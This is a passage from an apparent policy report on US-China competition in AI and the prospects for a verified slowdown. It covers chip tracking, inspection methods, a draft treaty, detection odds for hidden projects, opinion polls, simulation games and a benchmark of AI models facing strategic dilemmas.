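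Companies that slowed their research could also go on running AI for customers and, if necessary, the armed forces. Suppose the United States has nine units of computing power and China has one, and each uses half a unit for research. The United States would have 8.5 units left for other uses, 17 times China's 0.5. This is a good reason to doubt that slower research would leave the United States defenceless, but it is less convincing if a rival's better model could do things that no number of weaker ones could.

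Parrack adds that pacing may slow development less than people expect, because haste has already caused delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026, so a steadier company might have finished no later.

The history of the gap is a reason for caution about the 1.9 figure. American companies have had far more chips for years, yet Chinese models have stayed roughly seven months behind on average. If the Americans had been moving almost twice as fast, the gap should have grown quickly. Imitation may explain why it didn't, and chips may matter more now that AI does much of the research.

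The American lead in computing power is also divided among several competing companies. Parrack considers a case in which China pools its chips and the United States does not. If five American companies equally shared the country's nine units of computing power to China's one, each would have 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project. His figures imply that research speed rises with roughly the square root of computing power, so each company would be only about a third faster than the Chinese project. An American national project would restore the full advantage, but it would also turn a commercial contest into a more openly military one.

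### Which rival sets the pace

The two waiting periods in Amodei's second essay offer a rare way to distinguish between pressure from China and pressure from other companies. He wants an American law that makes every developer wait 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic voluntarily waits 14. The law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, so they would gain just as much on Anthropic whether it waited 60 days by law or by choice. But the law would make OpenAI, Google and xAI wait too.

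The extra 46 to 76 days are therefore a rough measure of what Anthropic will do only if its American competitors do it too. The measure is rough because Anthropic calls the 14 days an experiment, and it makes sense to start small with a new rule. Its new shareholders may also have made it more careful about giving up revenue. Still, competition with China doesn't easily explain the difference, and if Lifland's estimate is right, even the longer waiting period would delay full automation of AI research by less than the smallest published gap.

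Competition among American companies seems to be the main obstacle to a slowdown of a few weeks or months, and a domestic law could remove most of that obstacle. Competition with China becomes the bigger obstacle once the total delay reaches somewhere between three months and a year, depending on which measure of the lead is correct. It is therefore a serious objection to the extra year or two that Amodei wants, but a weak one to a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

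## Technical studies of verification

A slowdown longer than the American lead over China would require China to slow down too, and each government would want evidence that the other was keeping its promise. The amount of evidence each could get depends on what the agreement limits.

### Which limits leave traces

An agreement might limit any of four things:

- The size of training runs. Developers measure a run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, or FLOP. A frontier run keeps thousands of specialised chips busy for months, and the chips use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat, but so do chips doing other work.
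- The stock of chips. Chips are physical objects from a handful of factories, so they are the easiest thing to count.
- Dangerous uses, such as designing a biological weapon. These may need only one copy of a model on a few chips, with almost no outward sign.
- The speed of automated AI research. AI agents that do research run on the same chips as any other agents, so an inspector would have to know which model was running and what it was working on.

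Amodei's waiting period would be easier to check than research speed in general, because it only requires checking whether a company is using a particular model. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the verification hardware company Amodo, gives a similar example of what such hardware might prove, namely that the chips a developer uses for internal research are running only a model that has passed certain tests.

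Most research on verification concentrates on chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, explain that other inputs are harder to monitor, because electricity has too many other uses and data and algorithms take up very little space.

### The basic design

Yonadav Shavit set out the basic design for verifying AI training runs in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were working on. Developers would keep records that let an inspector confirm which declared training run had produced each snapshot. Governments would track chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

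Inspectors would need to examine only a sample. If a developer diverted 1% of its chips to a secret run, a random sample of 300 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But sampling works only if the snapshots have not been falsified and the inspectors know about all the chips.

Baker and colleagues turn these conditions into four questions: whether the developer did what it declared, whether that work complied with the rules, whether its known data centres were doing anything else, and whether it has data centres that nobody knows about. A careful cheat will look for the weakest check, so if three of the checks would each catch a violation 95% of the time and the fourth only 10%, the system has roughly a 10% chance of catching that cheat, and improving the other three won't help.

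The main methods differ in what they can reveal, what secrets they put at risk and how ready they are:

| Method | What it can reveal | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registries and supply-chain records | Who owns chips, and how many are missing | Size and customers of a chip industry | Partial records exist, but no international registry |
| Satellite images | Large undeclared data centres | Few beyond what is visible anyway | In use |
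| Energy monitoring | Sites with a large, constant demand for power | Electricity records | Possible where utilities cooperate |
| On-site inspections | Number and type of chips, signs of tampering | Equipment and layout, perhaps trade secrets | Usable now |
| Recording devices attached to chips or cables | Undeclared work in known data centres | Models and data, unless the analysis is sealed off | Small prototypes |
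| Security features inside chips | Which code and model a chip ran | Few if the features are secure | In some chips, but probably hackable |
| Re-running samples of training | Whether a declared run was real | Weights, code and data, unless sealed off | Small prototypes |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything that staff know | Whatever else staff disclose | Usable now, reliability unclear |
| Intelligence | Potentially any violation | No agreed limit | In use |

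The methods also differ in how much consent they require. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* distinguishes methods a state can use alone, such as satellite monitoring, from those that require inspector access or an agreement about hardware.

### Finding the chips

Chip records are a good starting point because so few companies can make advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-speed memory these processors need. Governments could track each new chip from these factories to a registered data centre.

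Existing chips are harder to account for. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but the facilities it identified housed only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think owners could be found for many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for, enough for ten secret clusters of 100,000 chips each.

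Foreign governments would also have fewer records of chips that China makes for itself, so export controls that push Chinese companies towards those chips may make this part of verification harder.

A registry would have to show that chips stay where their owners say they are. One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server nearby. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as novel but not invasive, unlike the established method of on-site inspection.

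Satellites can help find undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten measure a site's size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which stands out on a fairly small building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket. A 100-chip facility fits in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

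The limit of about 10,000 chips comes from that single public study, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But the limit assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors couldn't rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Electricity records have a similar weakness. A data centre uses power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The records also belong to local utilities, which a rival government may control.

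### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are doing. The simplest approach is physical inspection, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates as usable now, though it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that more physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. That makes verification possible sooner, but governments would have to accept more intrusion, which was often the obstacle in Cold War talks.

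Chips could instead keep their own records. A feature called secure boot is meant to ensure that a chip runs only approved system software, which could log the chip's work and sign the record. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for this. Individual researchers with small budgets have defeated leading companies' security features, and a government would have far more resources. China would also have to trust records from chips designed in America, and the United States would have to trust records from chips designed by Huawei. Replacing 4 million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

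Separate devices avoid some of these problems because both sides can examine a simple design before anyone installs it. A network tap copies a sample of the data passing between chips, and analysts compare it with the work the developer declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a cluster. Power sensors can show whether chips used more electricity than the declared work needed, but small amounts of secret work could fall within the measurement error.

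Inspectors can check a declared training run by repeating randomly chosen segments on their own chips and seeing whether the results approximately match. A match is evidence that the run happened as described, but it doesn't rule out a second run elsewhere, so inspectors also need to account for the rest of the developer's computing time. Developers might also fake the records, and tests for detecting such fakes are unfinished.

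Re-running training exposes a developer's weights, code and data, which are its most valuable secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, suggest a neutral data centre that the two states would build and guard together. A developer would first publish a cryptographic commitment, a short string that ties it to specific data without revealing them. It would later send the data to the centre, where a program would check that they matched the commitment and complied with the rules. Ideally, only the result would leave the building. Such a centre would be a major target for spies, and the two states would have to agree on every piece of equipment in it.

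### People who might talk

Whistleblowers and interviews need no new technology, and they can reveal violations of any kind. Baker and colleagues count 287 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-4, not including Microsoft staff, and 1,254 on Google's Gemini.

Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it is 94% if 287 people know and 26% if 30 do. A government that wants to cheat would therefore use a small, carefully chosen team. As AI does more of the research, such a team can do more. People would still have to build and maintain the data centres, but they may not know what the chips are for.

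A good whistleblower programme would also give staff regular meetings with inspectors, so that their own government couldn't easily silence them. Neither the US nor the Chinese government would readily allow this at its most important laboratories. Harack and colleagues think that checks that rely on staff are too unreliable to verify an agreement on their own, but that governments could set them up fairly quickly.

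Intelligence agencies can look for hidden projects without the other side's permission. But an agency that finds one may not want to show its evidence, because that could expose its source, and other countries may not believe an accusation without evidence.

### How soon the methods could work

In July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states couldn't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. They thought separate monitoring devices might take only several months to design, build and install, compared with several years to get new security features into a large share of the world's chips.

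The estimate of several months seems optimistic for anything beyond a first installation. Precise monitoring could require a device for every chip, and so millions of devices, although one per server rack would be enough if governments accepted larger errors. Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every practical problem they identified, but most of the technology still needed building or testing against determined opponents.

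Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running computations on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, operates racks on which a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods. The team publishes its results, including failures. Both descriptions come from Amodo, which would gain from more spending on verification. A rack holds dozens of chips, whereas a frontier data centre can have hundreds of thousands.

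The research also needs to involve both countries, since neither will trust a device that only the other has examined. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) brings together Chinese and Western researchers. In late November, they still described the methods as varying in maturity and needing further research and testing.

If the two governments agreed on a limit tomorrow, they would have to start by verifying it with inspectors, satellites, chip records, informants and spies. Those might be enough to verify a rough limit on very large data centres, but the governments would learn little from them about the speed of automated research.

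### A draft agreement to halt development

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement and press other countries to join.

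The main rules are strict:

- The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, took about four times as much.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.
- Members would ban research that makes general AI more capable or helps people evade verification.

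People could go on using existing models. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips, while engineers developed devices to reduce the need for it. Governments would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to enforce the research ban. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

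Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would have major drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections might leak secrets, the restrictions would hurt industry and financial markets, and governments could abuse their new powers over researchers and computing. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. A government that thinks the chance is far lower would probably find the treaty excessive. They also acknowledged in 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign.

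The level of a training limit largely determines which checks can enforce it. *How to Catch a GPU* compares the draft with other proposals, including one that would set the ban at 10²⁵ FLOP and two that would set it at 10²⁷. If each H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a hidden cluster would break these limits after the following times:

| Hidden cluster | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
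|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

Under the MIRI limit, inspectors have almost no chance of catching a large secret run while it is happening. They have to find the chips beforehand, which explains the rule about 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But satellites reliably find only sites about 600 times larger, so enforcing the rule depends on chip records, informants and inspections.

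With a limit of 10²⁷, a cluster small enough to avoid detection by satellite would need more than three years to reach it. A higher limit is therefore much easier to verify, but it also allows much more powerful models.

### Detection against a lead of a few months

Suppose all the checks together have a 20% chance each month of exposing a hidden project. The figure is only illustrative. The chance that the project is still secret after n months is 0.8ⁿ, so an 80% chance of exposure takes between seven and eight months. Other monthly rates give these results:

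| Chance of exposure each month | Exposed within 3 months | Exposed within 6 months | Time to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 47% | 15 months |
| 20% | 49% | 74% | 7.2 months |
| 36% | 74% | 93% | 3.6 months |

If the American lead is three to six months, a 20% monthly chance of detecting a hidden Chinese project is uncomfortably low. If the United States stopped while such a project continued at full speed, the project would have about an even chance of closing a three-month gap before anyone noticed. Washington would also need time to confirm the evidence and restart its own work. If that took two months, it would have to detect the project within the first month.

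But a hidden project would probably be slower than an open one because it would have fewer chips and staff. At half speed, it would need six months to make up a three-month lead, and the chance of exposure would rise to 74%. If the cheating state first had to spend a year building a secret data centre, with the same monthly risk, the chance of exposure before the project started would be 93%. This is a good reason to set up checks early, before anyone has hidden facilities ready. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state-run sites probably didn't exist yet.

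Using several verification methods also helps. Two independent checks that each have a 20% chance of success per month have a combined monthly chance of 36%, which halves the time needed to reach a cumulative 80%. But real checks are seldom fully independent. For example, a government that puts a small, loyal team in an underground site makes both satellites and whistleblowers less useful.

Slow detection of cheating would hurt China more than the United States. If the Americans cheated, China would have no lead to use up while it looked for evidence, and it would fall further behind every month. China may therefore want faster detection than the United States does, although it has the weaker AI industry and perhaps more reason to fear what inspectors would learn.

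### Evaluators in companies and inspectors in rival states

The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan could read internal messages, ask engineers what a training run was for and see whether a promised test took place. Most of this needs no new hardware.

Wagman points out that such evaluators solve the problem inside a laboratory, not between strategic rivals. American law could give them the right to enter, punish a company that lied to them and protect staff who spoke to them. If they suspected a hidden project, a court could order the company to hand over its bank records and its contracts for chips and power. OpenAI and Anthropic could both accept the findings of an evaluator that neither controls.

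An American inspector in China would see only what the Chinese government chose to show. No outside court could order a search of a military site, and an engineer who revealed a secret project might go to prison for treason. A Chinese inspector in the United States would face the same limits. An order like the one of June 2026, which barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, would also prevent that inspector from getting the level of access an evaluator has.

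States might try to build on each other's domestic evaluation systems. American evaluators would check American companies, Chinese officials would check Chinese ones, and the two governments would exchange results. But each government would then need a way to verify the other's checks, since Beijing has little reason to accept the word of an evaluator who answers to Washington. Koopmanschap and Barten leave this problem open.

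Companies can make much more use than rival states of inspectors who look around freely and exercise judgement. Between rival states, it is more promising to use a device or a sealed test to answer a narrow question, such as whether a known data centre is running only approved models. A domestic waiting period for American companies could begin with inspectors. A similar rule that included China would need devices or sealed tests, plus some way to find undeclared data centres.

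### What sceptics say, and how partial checks could still help

Sceptics have good reason to doubt that limits on computing power would last. Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 H100s today would need fewer than 10,000 in just over two years, which is about the scale at which satellites can no longer detect it reliably. In just over four years, it would need fewer than 1,000.

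That is why the MIRI draft also bans research, but a research ban is much harder to check than a limit on chips because a new algorithm may exist only in a few people's heads and on a laptop. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could prevent a given capability forever. They think verification could give governments time to understand the newest models and prepare defences before others can build similar ones. Verification is therefore more useful for a slowdown of a few years than for a halt of several decades.

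It is also hard to tell whether a model is dangerous, even with full access to it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, where detectors can identify a warhead by its radiation. Inspectors have no comparable instrument for AI, and methods for looking inside models don't yet give conclusive evidence. An agreement to test every model, even if verified, would therefore be only as reliable as the tests. This problem affects agreements on dangerous capabilities more than limits on chips, because inspectors can count chips without understanding what a model might do.

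Supporters of verification reply that checks can change what states do even if they don't catch every violation. Concealment also carries its own risks. Baker and colleagues note that a state hiding a data centre from satellites by putting it under water might need help from one of the few companies that know how to build one there, and someone at that company might reveal the project.

The payoffs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma models show how reliable the checks would have to be. Mutual restraint was worth 3 to each state, racing alone 4 and a mutual race 2. Suppose a state that is caught cheating ends up in a mutual race, and let d be the chance that it is caught before it finishes its project. Cheating is then worth 4(1 − d) + 2d on average, which is less than 3 if d is above 50%. If the checks have a 20% chance of detecting cheating each month, d is 49% for a three-month project and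 74% for a six-month one. The checks would therefore deter the six-month project but not the three-month one.

They would not deter a government that expected AI to bring lasting dominance. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, the chance of exposure in time would have to be above 87.5%, and reaching that level at the same monthly rate would take more than nine months.

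## Surveys and simulation exercises

Whether a government would accept a slowdown depends partly on how much it wants to win the AI race and how much it fears losing control of AI. Treaties and budgets reveal little about either motive, but pollsters can ask voters about both, and researchers can run simulations to observe how people act in the role of a president or chief executive.

### Safety rules against speed

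Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology, surveyed Americans in spring 2025 about the trade-off between AI rules and speed of development. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if it meant reducing the rules. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans and independents.

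The sponsor had no obvious reason to want this result, which makes it more credible. But the word "maintain" probably led more people to choose the cautious option, because it suggests that sensible rules already existed. The United States had no federal law on frontier AI safety at the time, and Gallup didn't ask which rules people wanted to keep. Gallup also didn't tell respondents how much slower development would be or who might get ahead as a result.

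Other pollsters have offered similar choices. In 2025 the Axios Harris poll asked what businesses should do, as The Daily Beast reported. That December, Fox News asked registered voters a version that named China. The AI Policy Institute favours regulation, but its questions in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) included the counterarguments. *Trump and AI*, an online poll conducted on 15 and 16 September 2026, just after Amodei's first essay on pacing, simply asked people which option they prioritised.

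| Poll | Who answered | Cautious option | Fast option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup), spring 2025 | US adults | Keep safety rules, even if slower: 80% | Go as fast as possible, even with fewer rules: 9% |
| Axios Harris, in The Daily Beast, 2025 | US public | Companies get AI right, even if slower: 77% | Companies advance quickly despite errors: 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Registered voters | Develop AI carefully: about 80% | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China: about 20% |
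| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards: 78% | No regulation: 8% |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Safety: 76% | Innovation: 12% |

The share choosing the cautious option hardly changes between polls. The fast option did best in the Axios Harris and Fox News polls, but almost nobody in either seems to have answered "not sure", which would push up the figures for both options. Support for speed was about the same when the question named China as when it asked about companies and didn't mention a foreign rival. The polls used different samples and wording, which could easily hide a small effect from naming China but would be less likely to hide a large one.

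Such steady numbers are also a little suspicious, because few people will tell a pollster that they oppose safety, and their answer has no consequences for them. Answers change much more when the cautious option is drastic. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. But when the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between safety standards and an outright ban on more powerful systems, they preferred standards by 66% to 21%. Voters preferred a temporary ban to no rules by 63% to 17%. So a poll can show majority support for a pause if the alternative is unattractive enough. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, fits this pattern, since Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

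### When the question names China

The most direct test of the argument that rules would help China is an April 2026 Change Research poll, which asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the American lead. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred the rules even if that meant potentially ceding the lead to China. Republicans were less keen, but more of them supported regulation than opposed it. The published summary gives no percentages for this question, so the majority may be small.

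The same company had found in March 2025 that most voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's AI development. Voters evidently want both, so politicians can accurately cite polls in support of either goal.

A warning about "potentially ceding the lead" is also likely to matter less to people who think the lead is already lost. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June 2026 which country was more advanced in developing AI. China was the answer for 36% and the United States for 12%, while 18% called them equal and a third weren't sure. Published measurements put Chinese models several months behind American ones. By those measurements, three times as many respondents had the order backwards as had it right.

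This fits poorly with the race models. If voters reasoned like the laggards in those models, a public that thinks China is ahead would be impatient with safety rules. Perhaps most voters don't see coming second as a disaster, or perhaps they haven't connected the race with safety rules.

The share of Americans who consider US leadership in AI important depends a good deal on which answers are counted. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) surveyed 2,000 people in spring 2025. It reports that 72% rated the importance of US leadership at 6 or more out of 10, and calls this a "resounding yes" to the idea that AI is a contest the country must win. In a Pew Research Center survey, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead, and another 34% said it was somewhat important. The combined 77% is close to RAND's figure,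 so the two surveys probably measured much the same opinion.

RAND also found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership, but were no more worried about China taking the lead. It suggests that many of them want the opportunities AI offers, and they would presumably want those even if China had no AI industry. Concern about Chinese AI doesn't always affect what people do. RAND notes that DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's app stores in January 2025, months before 72% of its sample rated their concern about a Chinese lead at 6 or higher. The people who downloaded the app may not have been the worried ones, but boycotts can't have been widespread.

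Fear of foreign attack does not seem to make people want faster AI development. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 87% of respondents thought AI attacks by foreign governments were at least somewhat likely. The partnership behind it also found 80% support for safety rules.

None of these questions measures enmity as the race models define it, because none has people choose between China winning and AI escaping human control. The nearest evidence is a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which people rated several priorities for government AI policy separately. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, while slightly under half said the same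 of competing with China. Many voters may therefore have fairly low enmity in the models' sense, although rating goals separately is easier than giving one of them up.

### Opinion after September 2026

The debate over slowing down doesn't seem to have changed many minds. In late July 2026, before most of the companies' leaders had called for slower development, YouGov found that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults the same question in slightly different words on 24–28 September, after Amodei's essay and Trump's refusal. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and 8% said too slow.

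People who say AI development is "too fast" may be worried about jobs rather than loss of control. About as many people wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers as keeping AI under human control. Ortutay and Sanders quote a truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry is a stream of self-driving trucks on the motorway near his home. A waiting period between models would do very little to address that worry, and he might not support a treaty with China that didn't cover self-driving trucks.

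Voters also say AI will affect how they vote. Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), published on 29 September, found that 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who backed stricter guardrails for AI. But these voters may still choose a different candidate because of the cost of living. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, so even people who care a great deal about AI may not know whom to vote for.

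This makes voter demand for a race a less likely explanation for why American governments avoid strict rules. Officials may be responding to intelligence about China, to companies, or to their own beliefs about what winning would bring. They may also think voters would punish them far more for losing than for rushing, and no poll taken while the United States is ahead can test that.

### Opinion in China

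Comparable Chinese data are scarce. The best come from an experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States. Each person chose between pairs of hypothetical policies with three features: whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or companies made the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. The features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

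Across all seven countries, people chose policies that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than policies that put innovation first. This gap is much smaller than the one in the Gallup poll, partly because some pairs contained two policies with the same aim, and probably also because people had other features to weigh. The preference for safety was clear in the United States. Chinese respondents also chose safety-first policies more often, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). It is therefore unclear whether the Chinese public wants safety first, but the result is no evidence that it wants speed. Support for regulating AI in general was higher in China than in most of the other countries.

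The results on international rules are less encouraging for a treaty. Americans had no clear preference between national and international regulation, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. People in the other five countries preferred international regulation. Support was therefore weakest in the two countries that would have to agree on a slowdown. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the leading AI powers have less to gain from sharing control. But the question was about regulation in general, not a deal in which the rival would accept the same limits. Across the whole sample, support for international rules was stronger for AI in warfare.

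Public opinion probably affects Chinese policy less directly than American policy, and some Chinese respondents may have been careful about what they told a survey company. Decision-makers also differ from the average citizen. In the pooled results, respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than other respondents.

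Surveys of experts, including the earlier one of 272 specialists, haven't separated the effects of competition between states from those of competition between companies.

### Testing arguments on people

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested whether different arguments about an arms race would change Americans' views. The survey company YouGov interviewed 2,000 people for their report, according to the Future of Humanity Institute. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of the report published the following year, describes the test. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. Some people then read one of three short news articles:

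- The first said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, and quoted a national security official.
- The second warned that the race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The third gave the same warning but appealed to common humanity, and quoted Stephen Hawking.

All participants then rated two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the race worse. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. On average, participants weakly agreed with both, and their ratings of the two were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05).

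Only the article quoting Musk made a clear difference, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The nationalist article had little effect, but people in every group had already read that a race was under way, so the experiment tested only what a further argument adds to that claim. It can't show how people would have answered if nobody had mentioned a race, and appeals to rivalry may still influence people. The result is also dated, since most of the public had never used a chatbot in 2018.

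GovAI also asked how likely it was that the two countries could cooperate on particular problems. The average answer was 48% for making AI systems share human values and 40% for preventing AI surveillance that violates civil liberties. In the trust dilemma with a threshold of two-thirds, a state with 48% confidence in its rival would race. With the more optimistic payoffs that Katzke and Futerman used, the same confidence would be more than enough for it to cooperate. The comparison is loose because people were judging whether cooperation was possible, not whether China would keep a promise, but it suggests that ordinary Americans had partial trust.

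In summer 2025, the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland showed 1,202 adults the case for and against five proposals in Congress for regulating AI. Many found the argument that regulation could harm innovation convincing, but majorities in both parties still supported all five proposals. They also supported a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. These results are better evidence than answers to a one-line question, because people had heard the opposing case before they answered. But a treaty on weapons is easier to support than one that limits the products people use at work.

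### Role-playing a race

In a survey nobody answers back. Role-playing games add a rival who can bluff, cheat or accept an offer.

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an early version of Intelligence Rising, the best-known of these simulation exercises. Teams play the US and Chinese governments and leading AI companies. Over several rounds they invest in research, make policy and negotiate, while facilitators work out the consequences. Because companies and governments are separate players, a government's goals may differ from those of its own companies.

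Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 of these games in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. Players often reached international agreements, but these were fragile. Poor cybersecurity could undo a lead, and an unexpected crisis could change the direction of a game. Good outcomes almost always required coordination between players who had strong incentives to compete. Such outcomes were most likely when players recognised the danger early, built trust over a long period and then agreed on strict verification.

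This closely fits the models of mistrust, but it isn't independent support for them, because the game's designers study AI risk and know the same theories. They decided how dangerous advanced AI would be and how much racing would help a team. If the rules make careless development end in disaster, careful teams will do better. The lessons also come from facilitators' experience of the games, which can reveal recurring patterns but not a reliable rate of cooperation.

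In the RAND Corporation's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants play senior American officials at a meeting of the National Security Council. In one scenario, described in a 2025 report, they have to respond to a huge cyberattack that uncontrolled AI agents may have carried out. The participants' preferred response depended heavily on who they thought was responsible. This matters for the American–Chinese incident channel, because the two governments may need to agree on who caused an incident before they can cooperate on it. But because no Chinese team makes its own decisions, such an exercise can't measure how often rivals cooperate.

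Because players in these games face no real consequences, some will take risks they would never take in office. Others will cooperate because they know the organisers care about safety. An American playing China's president may also act as Americans imagine he would. And two teams that met that morning have no history comparable to the spy balloon, the chip controls or decades of suspicion. If anything, that missing history should make agreement easier than it would be in reality, so it is worrying that the agreements are fragile.

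### Why people race in games but not in polls

Most people choose safety in polls, but participants in the laboratory race experiment often chose the unsafe option. This is surely partly because caution could make them lose the game, whereas poll respondents risk nothing by choosing it.

The two results are compatible. A voter who supports safety rules is choosing for every American company at once, so no company gains by being the only careless one, whereas a player in a race game can restrain only himself. The formal models predict this difference, because someone in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely want a rule that binds everybody and still race without one. Anthropic's two waiting periods are a real-world example.

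Voters who say they would accept strict rules even if China took the lead are harder to explain with the models. Even in a trust dilemma, nobody chooses to hold back alone, so these voters must either fear advanced AI a great deal or not have thought much about the consequences of falling behind. For designing a treaty, it would be more useful to ask people whether they would support slowing down if inspectors could confirm that China was slowing down too, and how much doubt about the inspectors they would tolerate.

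### AI models in the same dilemmas

Researchers have also tested what AI models choose, which will matter if officials ask the models for advice. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 1,535 invented high-stakes scenarios, each built on a simple game. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or accelerate while a rival makes the same choice. The models failed to pick the action that was best for everyone in 39% of cases. In prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus picked it 98% of the time, DeepSeek V3.2 8% and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%, so which model a minister consults could matter more than the details of the dilemma. In trust dilemmas, the average was 57%, and Claude 4.5 Opus dropped to 70%. Changing the games improved results by up to 31%, and adding a mediator helped most. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, and another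 AI model, GPT-5.1, wrote the scenarios, so the exact rates are weak evidence of the advice a government would get today.
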